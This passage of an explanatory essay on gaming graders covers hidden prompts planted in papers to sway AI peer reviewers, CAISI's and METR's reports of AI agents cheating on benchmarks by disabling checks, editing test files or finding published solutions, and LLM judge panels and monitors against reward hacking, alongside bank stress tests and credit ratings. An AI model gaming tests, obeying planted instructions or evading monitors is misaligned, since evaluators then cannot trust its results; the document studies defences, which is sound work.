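Some reviewers of scientific papers ask a language model to assess the papers for them. In 2025 readers discovered that some authors had hidden instructions for these models in their papers, for example in white text on a white page. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv.

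| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A review following a detailed outline, with strengths to praise | 3 |

These hidden instructions may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one that told the model not to mention weaknesses. The model still mentioned some. It gave the paper a very high rating, but its review was similarly positive without the hidden text.

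Other experiments have found clearer effects. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, hidden instructions led several reviewing systems to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. Some models were highly vulnerable and others much more resistant. An author who hides instructions without knowing which model a reviewer will use therefore can't predict whether they will work, and leaves evidence of the attempt in the paper.

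A conference can find white text fairly easily by comparing the text in the file with what appears on the page. Changes to the visible text are harder to deal with. The same survey describes experiments in which rewording an abstract without changing its meaning raised the scores AI reviewers gave. In another experiment, AI reviewers gave favorable assessments to papers that an AI agent had written without doing any real experiments. Rewording is also hard to ban, because authors are supposed to make their papers clear. A better defence is to have a person check whether the evidence supports the claims.

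### Agents that passed without doing the task

An AI agent can also game a test while taking it. Agents can run code and sometimes use the internet, and a script usually decides whether they have succeeded. Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found when it searched its old test records for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built the task, even if the agent breaks no stated rule.

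| Test | Intended task | What some agents did | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking puzzle | Found the published solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Looked up the later, corrected code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Disabled a check or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a particular security flaw | Crashed the server in another way | 4.8% |

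Low averages can hide differences between models. CAISI reports that all five cases in the third row came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Each of the five models tried 498 tasks, so the rate was 1 percent for o4-mini and zero for the other four. A 1 percent rate is enough to change the order of two models whose scores are less than a point apart.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't help because the grader restores those files before scoring.

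CAISI found these cases with another set of AI graders. Several language models read each record and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10, and the tool flagged records with an average of at least 5. Staff then checked every successful case by hand. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases the models had missed, so the rates are minimums.

The rates also describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may cheat more. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

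CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also found that some of its rules had been unclear. It had never told agents on CVE-Bench that they must use the named flaw, so crashing the server another way wasn't clearly against the rules. Under the new instructions, this counts as a failure. OpenAI went further and retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026, according to R&D World.

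Evaluators can also replace a crude script with an LLM judge. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that change in October 2026 for its score of how reliably agents run commands. The old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors. The LLM judge considers what each command was for, which should make it more accurate on ordinary work. But because it interprets what an agent did, the agent may be able to mislead it with words, which wouldn't work on a fixed rule.

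### Practising before the attempt that counts

Unlike an arranger with its own copy of a rating model, a developer on Arena has to build each variant and wait for at least 1,000 votes on it, so even 27 attempts are expensive. But by the earlier bell-curve arithmetic, the best of 27 attempts gains about half as much from luck as the best of 10,000.

Outsiders can game a grader much better if they can practise on it or a close substitute. Zheng and colleagues needed only one official entry on AlpacaEval because they had already run 384 rounds of trial and error, scoring the text on 10 public questions each time, for at least 3,840 practice verdicts. A limit of one entry per person would not have stopped them. ABN Amro prepared similarly by simulating its CPDO before Standard and Poor's had finished a model.

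Some judges are easier to reproduce for testing than others. Anyone could pay to use the exact model that judged AlpacaEval. Researchers submitting a paper don't know which chatbot a reviewer will use, but they can try the popular ones. No one can reproduce Arena's voters, but Singh and colleagues report a 98.6 percent correlation between Arena-Hard's results and the public rankings, so a developer could use Arena-Hard to discard weak variants before testing the rest on real users.

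An agent has the best opportunity to game its score when the scoring code is part of the task. R&D World reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found gaming in up to 100 percent of runs on certain research tasks where the model could see how the script would score it. That is far above the rates CAISI found, but METR used different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from seeing the code.

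## Secret graders: bank stress tests and hidden AI judges

If practising on a grader makes it easier to game, one obvious defence is to keep the grader secret. Morgenson and Story (2010), in *Rating Agency Data Aided Wall Street in Mortgage Deals*, explain that before the crisis the rating agencies instead published their models, to make ratings less secretive. Issuers that could run the models would not be surprised by a weak rating, which might make their bonds harder to sell or force them to pay more interest. A Fitch spokesman told them that the company had made its models public after critics called the agencies opaque. Dan Rosen, a member of Fitch's academic advisory board, called this "a bit of a Catch-22", because the agencies had to explain their methods, but doing so sometimes let people game them.

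The agencies might not have been able to keep their models secret for long anyway. Goldman Sachs hired a ratings expert from Fitch in 2005, and ABN Amro employed two people who had worked at Standard & Poor's. A bank can learn a good deal about a secret model by hiring people from the agency that uses it, which most investors can't do.

### Why the Federal Reserve hid its models

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, kept the models it uses to grade banks secret for years. Since the financial crisis, it has run regular stress tests on the largest banks. It uses its models to project how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, then uses the result to set the bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra capital the bank must hold. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed described these models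 only broadly until 2018. From 2019, it disclosed more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models worked on made-up loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal the models in full.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended the secrecy in 2016. "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system," he said, by taking risks that the test did not capture well. Suppose a bank knows that two types of loan would each lose 6 percent in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts 6 percent for the first and 4 percent for the second. If the bank moved $10 billion from the first type to the second, its projected losses would fall by $200 million, but it would be no safer.

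Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still face an unexpected, costly failure. A secret model may also be wrong even if it is hard to game, and Kupiec says in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that nobody outside the Fed could check whether the confidential models were accurate.

### How the models became public

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise its stress tests, and groups representing large banks sued it the same month. They complained that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results, according to Hintze (2026). Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

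On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its stress test models, how it designs the hypothetical recessions, and the recessions it planned to use in 2026. The documents included the models' equations, variables and assumptions. The board had voted 6–1 to publish them. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the industry celebrated while critics feared gamesmanship.

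The board finalized most of the proposal on September 30, 2026, again by a 6–1 vote. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will seek comment every year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 gives the fullest account of the decision in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The yearly comments will cover the scenarios and any major changes to the models. The averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only results from models the public has been able to comment on.

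The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the rules, arguing that public participation makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan their capital. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against them, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thought the test was becoming increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. He would keep stress tests as a flexible way for supervisors to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

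The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging each bank's results over two years would typically halve the swings by itself if results in different years are independent. If a bank's results in three successive years are A, B and C, its two-year average goes from (A + B)/2 to (B + C)/2. That is a change of (C − A)/2, typically half as large as the change from B to C. Averaging could therefore have addressed much of the complaint about volatility even if the models had stayed secret.

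It is too early to say whether publication has led to gaming. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any test since the Fed reformed them in 2020. But this could have other causes, because the Fed sets a new scenario each year and had proposed changes to the models for 2026. The banks also had less reason than usual to game that test, because the Fed had decided in February to leave their buffers unchanged until 2027 (*Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

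### When hiding the test works

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents a mathematical model of the choice between secrecy and disclosure. A bank decides whether to buy a risky asset, and it knows better than the regulator how the asset would do in a crisis. The regulator sees only a noisy estimate from its own model, and the bank passes if that estimate is above a threshold. The bank sometimes wants the asset even when it would be bad for society. If the bank buys the asset and fails the test, it must give up the asset and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

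If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys whenever it will pass. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys only when

q × u − (1 − q) × c ≥ 0

where q is its chance of passing, u is its gain from the asset and c is its cost of failing.

Suppose the asset is a batch of loans that is equally likely to be good or bad. The test passes a good batch 80 percent of the time and a bad batch 30 percent of the time. The bank gains $1 million if the batch passes, whether it is good or bad, while society gains $4 million from a good batch and loses $6 million from a bad one. The table shows society's average gain.

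| Bank's cost of failing | Loans it buys under secrecy | Society's gain under secrecy | Society's gain under disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | Good and bad | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| $1 million | Good only | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| $5 million | None | 0 | $0.7 million |

In the middle row, secrecy works because the bank uses what it knows about the loans to avoid bad ones, which it expects to fail. In the bottom row, the bank is so afraid of failing that it gives up good loans too, and disclosure is better.

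The regulator can fix the problem in the bottom row by making the secret test easier. If good loans pass 90 percent of the time and bad loans 50 percent, the bank with a $5 million cost of failing will buy the good loans and still avoid the bad ones. Society then gains $1.8 million on average. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, a regulator that can set the threshold freely always does better by keeping its estimate secret than by revealing it.

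The result can fail when the regulator has to use one threshold for very different banks. For example, one bank might not mind failing, while another won't risk it. The first buys both kinds of loan whether or not the test is secret. The second buys neither under secrecy, but under disclosure it buys loans that it knows will pass. With the original test, disclosure therefore adds $0.7 million to society's average gain.

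Partial disclosure can also beat full secrecy, especially when a bank loses little by failing. In the earlier example with a $0.2 million cost of failing and the original test, suppose the regulator announces its estimate only when it is very high, which happens for 60 percent of good loans and 20 percent of bad ones. Without an announcement, bad loans have only a 12.5 percent chance of passing, so the bank avoids them, but it still buys good loans, which have a 50 percent chance. Society's average gain rises from $0.7 million to $1 million, although the bank still buys bad loans when the regulator has announced a high estimate for them.

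The Fed tests many banks at once, so the argument about different banks may apply to it, but the model doesn't show how different they would have to be. The model also leaves out learning, since its bank takes the test only once. A real bank sees its result every year and can use it to guess at the Fed's models. Leitner and Williams mention another danger in showing how the Fed's models treat sample portfolios, as the Fed began to do in 2019. Too many banks might buy something close to those samples because they know how the test will score them, and they would then lose money together.

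### Faking a high income by phone

The theory takes the regulator's model as given, but a grader can also be redesigned so that people gain less by gaming it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this in Kenya, where lenders use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about their phone use, such as how many texts they sent.

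In some weeks people had no reason to change their behavior. In others the app paid them to do more or less of one thing, which let the researchers measure how easy each behavior was to change. They assumed that the effort of changing a behavior grows with the square of the change. If a scoring rule pays β for each unit of a behavior, a person whose natural level is x will then move to

x + β/c

where c measures how hard the behavior is to change. If a rule pays 2 shillings for each text and c is 0.1, the person sends 20 extra texts. If it pays the same for each incoming call and c is 2, the person arranges only one extra call.

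The researchers estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, the lender could subtract 20, but because some people can game the rule more easily than others, the number of texts partly measures skill at gaming. The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule uses the weights that give the smallest error after people have responded to them, so it can give less weight to behaviors that are easy to fake.

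In the final weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some people knew only the target and the reward. Others also saw the rule's weights and had a calculator that showed what they would earn. Revealing the weights reduced the performance of standard rules by 23 percent and that of strategy-robust rules by 9.3 percent. The strategy-robust rules therefore avoided about 59 percent of the loss in performance from disclosure, with a standard error of 19 percentage points.

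These percentages may not carry over to better graders. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income even when nobody was gaming the rules. The researchers also limited each rule to three behaviors, partly so people could read it on a small screen. A rule with hundreds of inputs would be harder to understand even if the lender published it.

Withholding a rule doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. He worked out the lender's algorithms, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

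*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites a larger case of gaming after disclosure. Local officials in Colombia learned the eligibility rule for a government program, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

Secrecy can also make a grader less accurate if honest people guess wrong. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule, and give a condition under which it is positive. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 600, and knows that applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points, so it sets the cutoff at 620. If applicants know the cutoff, those at 600 or above can reach it and those below can't,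 so the lender makes no mistakes. But if the cutoff is secret, someone with a score of 610 may assume the cutoff is 600 and do nothing, and the lender will reject a good borrower.

### How many tries reveal a bias

Whether secrecy protects an AI judge depends largely on how many answers an outsider can have it score. If the score is a weighted sum of ten features with no random error, an outsider can find every weight with 11 queries, by submitting one answer and then ten variants that each change one feature.

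A judge that returns only pass or fail gives less away. Suppose ordinary answers pass 20 percent of the time and an outsider wants to know whether some feature, such as a confident opening, raises that rate. The outsider submits n answers with the feature and n without it. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, n must be

n = 4 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (r − p)²

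where p is the pass rate without the feature and r is the pass rate with it.

| Pass rate without the feature | Pass rate with it | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 20% | 30% | 296 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,112 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,632 |

An author who submits one paper to a conference can't detect even the largest of these biases from the verdict, and a company with a few entries on a leaderboard can't do much better. A hidden prompt or rubric is an obstacle for them unless they can practise on a similar judge, as Zheng and colleagues did with their constant answer.

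### A policy needs only the score

A policy in training receives a score for every answer, so each answer works as a query to the judge. One run in the study of exposure by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 graded answers, enough to test for the smallest bias in the table 11 times over. If only 2 percent of those answers shared a feature, that would still give about 1,500 examples, enough to reveal a five-point difference in pass rates. Nobody has to run the test, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever passes more often.

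A developer therefore gains little by hiding the rubric from a policy that is still trained on the rubric's scores. Wang and colleagues' policies learned to exploit planted biases from the scores alone.

Hiding the grader's text can still help when a model could otherwise read it, as it could on METR's tasks. A model that reads the text can find an obscure flaw and exploit it immediately. Without the text, it would have to stumble on the right trick before training could reward it, which may never happen if the trick is rare enough.

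To keep a grader secret from a policy in training, a developer has to withhold the grader's scores as well as its instructions. Even a gold check that stays out of training can become less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model, because the highest score tends to include some chance error in that version's favor. Withholding the scores also doesn't help if the hidden judge has the same weakness as the training judge, as happened with the policy that invented platform rules.

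### Mistakes and favors that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't correct a grader they can't examine. The coding error in the Moody's CPDO model might have lasted longer if an investment bank had not had its own version to compare it with. The Fed also took two provisions of its final rules from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

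The same problem can arise with an AI judge. Suppose a rubric for medical answers lists an outdated drug dose. A developer whose model gives the current dose will see a low score, but can't tell without the rubric whether the model or the judge is wrong. The developer may even train the model to give the old dose. If the rubric is public, any doctor who reads it can report the mistake.

Secrecy also makes it easier to favor someone. Griffin and Tang could show that Standard and Poor's had used a looser AAA standard than the one it had published, because they could compare the two. A company that keeps its rubric secret can remove a rule that hurts its own model, and readers of the results won't be able to tell.

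A developer can reduce these drawbacks without publishing the rubric in advance. It can let an independent auditor inspect the judge and rerun a sample of its verdicts. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the rubric before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if even one word does. When the developer later releases the rubric, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the rules after seeing the scores. Someone still has to read the rules to judge whether they were fair.

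It also helps to disclose the goal even when the scoring details are secret. The Kenyan participants who could not see the weights still knew what the app was meant to predict. An AI developer can tell contestants that a medical answer must be accurate and mention serious risks, while keeping the test questions and the judge's exact wording private. If the developer hides the goal too, some contestants will fail only because they misunderstood the task. CAISI's unclear rules on CVE-Bench created this risk.

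## Several graders at once: double ratings and panels of judges

Hiding a grader does little against a policy that trains on its scores, but a developer can also use several graders, so that an answer that exploits a flaw in one still has to score well with the others. Bond investors relied on second ratings in a similar way before 2008. Fender and Kiff report that people commonly regarded CDOs as a "two ratings market", in which a second opinion would filter out large mistakes. Griffin and colleagues found that investors accepted lower interest on AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard and Poor's than on those rated by only one.

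### Nearly every CDO had a second rating

*Credit Rating Crisis* counts the ratings on about 29,000 bonds that CDOs owned, including about 3,800 tranches of other CDOs.

| Number of ratings | Share of all bonds | Share of CDO tranches | Downgraded by January 2008 (all bonds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 2.4% | – |
| One | 6.2% | 0.9% | 12.8% |
| Two | 59.3% | 77.4% | 16.2% |
| Three | 26.8% | 19.2% | 21.8% |

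Bonds with three ratings had the most downgrades, perhaps because complicated bonds were harder to rate and also needed more ratings to sell. To account for this, Benmelech and Dlugosz controlled for the type of bond and when it was issued. They then found that bonds with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than bonds with more than one.

Standard and Poor's supplied 70 percent of the single ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a draft of the same study, found that the bonds rated only by Standard and Poor's did worst. When the agency updated its CDO criteria in December 2005, it put 35 tranches from 18 deals under review, and no other agency had rated 14 of those deals. Among bonds that started at AAA, though, which agency gave the rating made no detectable difference.

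A second rating seldom differed from the first. Fender and Kiff cite a 2003 study by the consultancy NERA, which found that the average difference between two agencies' ratings of the same tranche was 0.15 notches or less. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Standard and Poor's and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81 percent of the bonds they both rated.

Published ratings make the agencies seem to have agreed more than they did, because an issuer could leave out a low rating. If three agencies would have given a tranche AAA, AAA and A, investors might have seen only the two AAAs. The agencies also started from quite different assumptions, and their grades matched partly because each adjusted its result towards its competitor's.

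Two honest, separate AAA ratings would still have meant little if both agencies had made the same mistake. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, about 70 percent of the assets were tied to home loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. The rating models did not properly account for a nationwide fall in house prices.

Suppose each of two agencies wrongly gives AAA to 10 percent of bad deals. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of bad deals get two AAAs. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a housing assumption that both agencies make, at least 8 percent of bad deals get two AAAs, and the second agency catches at most a fifth of the first agency's mistakes.

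### Europe's double-rating rule

In 2013 the European Union made the second rating compulsory. Under Regulation 462/2013, an issuer that wants a rating for a structured product must hire at least two agencies, and they must rate it independently of each other. The issuer must also consider hiring an agency with no more than 10 percent of the market, and keep a record if it decides not to.

Requiring two ratings makes rating shopping less rewarding. Suppose four agencies would rate a deal with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one notch. An arranger that shows investors only the best of the four ratings gains about 1.03 notches on average. If it has to show two, investors who go by the lower one see a rating that is only about 0.30 notches too high on average. The rule can't correct a mistake that all four agencies make, and it doesn't stop them from loosening their criteria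 to match each other.

Its effect is hard to measure because it leaves few European deals with a single rating for researchers to compare. Deals where the second rating was optional provide some indirect evidence. Owlett (2016), in a student thesis, repeated the comparison by Griffin and colleagues on CDOs issued after the crisis. The agencies downgraded deals with two ratings less often than deals with one, the opposite of the earlier result. But issuers had chosen how many ratings to buy, and more of them chose one than before. If they bought a second rating mainly for their better deals, requiring one for every deal would not make the rest any safer.

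Owlett also found that the two agencies disagreed less often about AAA ratings than before, and took this as a sign that issuers were sounding them out informally. A rule about formal appointments does not prevent informal contact. Vink, Nawas and van Breemen (2019) studied CDOs backed by company loans. They found that, before 2007, more complex deals were more likely to have two ratings, and that the agencies had probably matched each other's grades. The second opinion was therefore least independent on the deals that were hardest for investors to judge.

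### What five similar judges are worth

The same problem limits panels of AI judges, and a short formula shows by how much. Suppose m graders each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is made up of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the error variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

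With five graders and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the variance of their average score is 0.68σ², where σ² is the variance of a single grader's score. Averaging n independent graders would give a variance of σ²/n, so the panel reduces variance as much as 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5, independent graders would.

| Graders on the panel | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 | Worth if r = 0.9 |
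|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand graders together are less accurate than two independent ones. In the earlier bell-curve example, a single grader choosing from 100 answers picked one with an average quality of 1.77, and a perfect grader would have reached 2.51. Five independent graders would reach 2.29, but five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would reach only 1.94.

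Real panels seem to be about this redundant. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four models was worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56.

They also prove a limit on how much quality a developer can expect to lose by trusting a panel to choose the best of K answers. If extreme errors are no more common than on a bell curve, the average loss is at most

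2√(2v log K)

where v is the error variance of the panel's average and the logarithm is natural. Replacing one grader with the panel of five lowers v from 1 to 0.68. But the limit returns to its old value if the developer then searches about 870 answers instead of 100. This is a ceiling, and the actual loss may be much smaller, but it shows how a harder search can use up the benefit of a panel.

### Errors that agreement hides

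Suppose every judge on a panel gives 2 extra points to an answer with neat headings. The scores would be the same if headings really made answers 2 points better, so nobody can tell from the scores alone that the judges are wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is true of any error the judges share. Disagreement reveals only the errors that vary from judge to judge, which averaging already reduces. A panel's level of agreement therefore doesn't show whether its average score is accurate.

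In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models shared an error when grading explanations of why some types of merchant are riskier for payment companies. On a ten-point scale, the models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than those of 26 payments industry experts. Averaging the five models' scores doesn't remove that gap. If the gap is the same for every explanation, it doesn't change which one ranks first, but it matters when an answer must reach a fixed score to pass.

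Averaging helps more with a bias that only one judge has. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanations 0.77 points higher than the other models did, which adds only about 0.15 to a five-model average. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own work about 0.3 points lower than the others did. Those two came closest to the human experts, so removing the judges that looked too harsh would have removed the most accurate ones.

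A developer needs outside evidence to find errors that the judges share, and that evidence has errors too. If the developer compares the panel with one expert, the expert's mistakes look like mistakes that all the judges share. If the panel's error variance is 0.68 and the expert's is 0.5, and their errors are independent, the developer would estimate the panel's error variance at 1.18.

Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures with independent errors. The developer subtracts any constant differences, then multiplies the panel's difference from the first expert by its difference from the second for each answer. The average product is 0.68, because the two experts' errors cancel out. But independent errors are hard to get from models. When they tried two models from different families as outside measures, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school math problems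 but −0.21 on open-ended questions. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended questions.

### The mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement

A developer can use the lowest score instead of the average, or subtract a penalty from the average when the graders disagree. Here the penalty is the standard deviation of the three scores.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
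|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and plain | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Disputed | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Polished but wrong | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

Of the first two answers, the disputed one scores higher under the mean, and the plain one scores higher under the two stricter rules. The stricter rules are right if the disputed answer fooled two graders, but wrong if it is excellent and the third grader misread it. The polished answer scores highest under all three rules because no grader noticed its mistake.

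Researchers tested such rules on reward models in 2023. Coste and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining reward models often reduced over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues confirmed this in *Helping or Herding?*, but found that policies could still exploit failures shared by every reward model on the panel. Panels whose models already differed before preference fine-tuning gave more protection than panels of separately fine-tuned copies of one base model.

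Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on 120 school math problems, using five models as graders. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 of the problems had at least one right answer.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single grader | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |

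For this task, the choice of rule hardly mattered, since none of the differences from the mean was large enough to rule out chance. The panel chose a correct answer on 2.8 percent more of the problems than the average single grader did, which was just enough to rule out chance. It also clearly reduced how much the winning score overstated an answer's quality, but it still missed most of the correct answers.

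### Leaving out the disputed answers

During training, a developer can also keep the model from learning from an answer when the judges disagree about it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested this in *Judging the Judges* (2026) by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, with pairs of judges that scored answers against a rubric. If two judges' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the researchers gave the answer the average reward of its group, so that GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

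For one pair of judges, they also gave more weight to the more confident judge. They used the probabilities each judge assigned to the possible ratings to calculate that judge's average rating and variance, then weighted the average by 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a variance of 0, so its rating of 4 gets a weight of 1. The second has a variance of 1, so its average of 3 gets a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 if both judges had equal weight.

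The table shows the policies' scores on HealthBench, the test of medical answers. The untrained policy scored 25.7.

| Source of the reward | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 29.6 | 33.8 |
| Second judge alone | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| Both judges, all answers | 30.7 (plain average) | 33.0 (weighted by confidence) |
| Both judges, disputed answers left out | 34.7 | 36.4 |

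Simply combining two judges was no better than using the better judge alone. Leaving out disputed answers raised the score by 3 to 4 points with either pair, although with the first pair it affected only about 5 percent of answers.

The result depended heavily on the limit the researchers chose. On a smaller set of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the first pair scored 31.4 with no answers left out and 33.0 with the 1.2-point limit. A limit of 1.4 points, which left out only 2 percent of answers, lowered the score to 27.3. It is unclear why leaving out so few answers would lower the score so much, but luck in individual training runs may be part of the explanation. The researchers also chose the limit using those 1,000 questions, which are part of the full test, so the HealthBench gain may be somewhat overstated. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, they trained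 each version five times. Their method scored 41.2 percent and the best single judge 40.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Leaving out disputed answers also does nothing about a fault that both judges share. If both reward extra length, they will agree about a padded answer and it will stay in the training data. Before training, about 4 percent of the policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training on a single judge, the share was 16 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 43 percent with GPT-4o mini, 76 percent with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97 percent with gpt-oss-120b. Leaving out disputed answers can also discard a useful warning, such as when one judge spots dangerous medical advice that the other has missed.

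### A grader that only audits

Researchers can also use a panel only to check the results of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues contrast their method with a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained on one grader's scores and used a panel of three judges from different model families to look for reward hacking. Such a panel can be useful even if it is less accurate than the grader used in training, because training never rewards the policy for fooling the panel.

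Audits can detect gaming early. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained policies to write summaries that GPT-4 would score highly, and collected human ratings at ten checkpoints during training. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61. An automatic check on this correlation raised an alarm at the fourth checkpoint. Across the experiments, the alarms typically came three checkpoints before people noticed that the answers were getting worse.

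The researchers also tested how much the judge's scores depended on formatting and content. They changed only an answer's formatting, then only its content, and had the judge score each version. The judge gave one answer 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Removing the formatting lowered the judge's score by 0.31, but changing the content raised it by 0.12. Another answer got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people, and its score depended more on its content.

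Combined with the correlation check and a test for faulty reasoning, these tests formed a system whose alarms were correct about 74 percent of the time and which caught about 79 percent of the cases that human raters had identified. It did better than an alarm based on disagreement among several reward models, as one would expect if those models shared many of their errors. The policies could still have learned to avoid it. The share of correct alarms fell to 66 percent against deliberate attempts to evade the tests.

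An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, and Standard and Poor's was slow to act when subprime arrears grew. When alarms went off during training, Akter and colleagues switched judges, penalized excessive formatting or removed suspect data. Human raters preferred the answers of policies trained with these measures 8.3 percentage points more often.

### Turning the audit into a penalty

If training takes points away from every answer an auditor flags, the auditor in effect becomes another training judge, and the policy can earn more by fooling it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this with a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems, where a loophole let the policy pass the tests without solving the problem. The auditor was either an LLM judge or a probe, a small classifier applied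 to the policy's internal activity. With either auditor, most policies still learned to use the loophole.

The rewards help to explain why. A program earned 0.5 points if it ran and 3 more if it passed the tests, while a flagged answer lost 3. An auditor that is right 90 percent of the time, with random mistakes, makes cheating unprofitable:

- Cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average.
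- Honest attempts, of which about 35 percent succeed, earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

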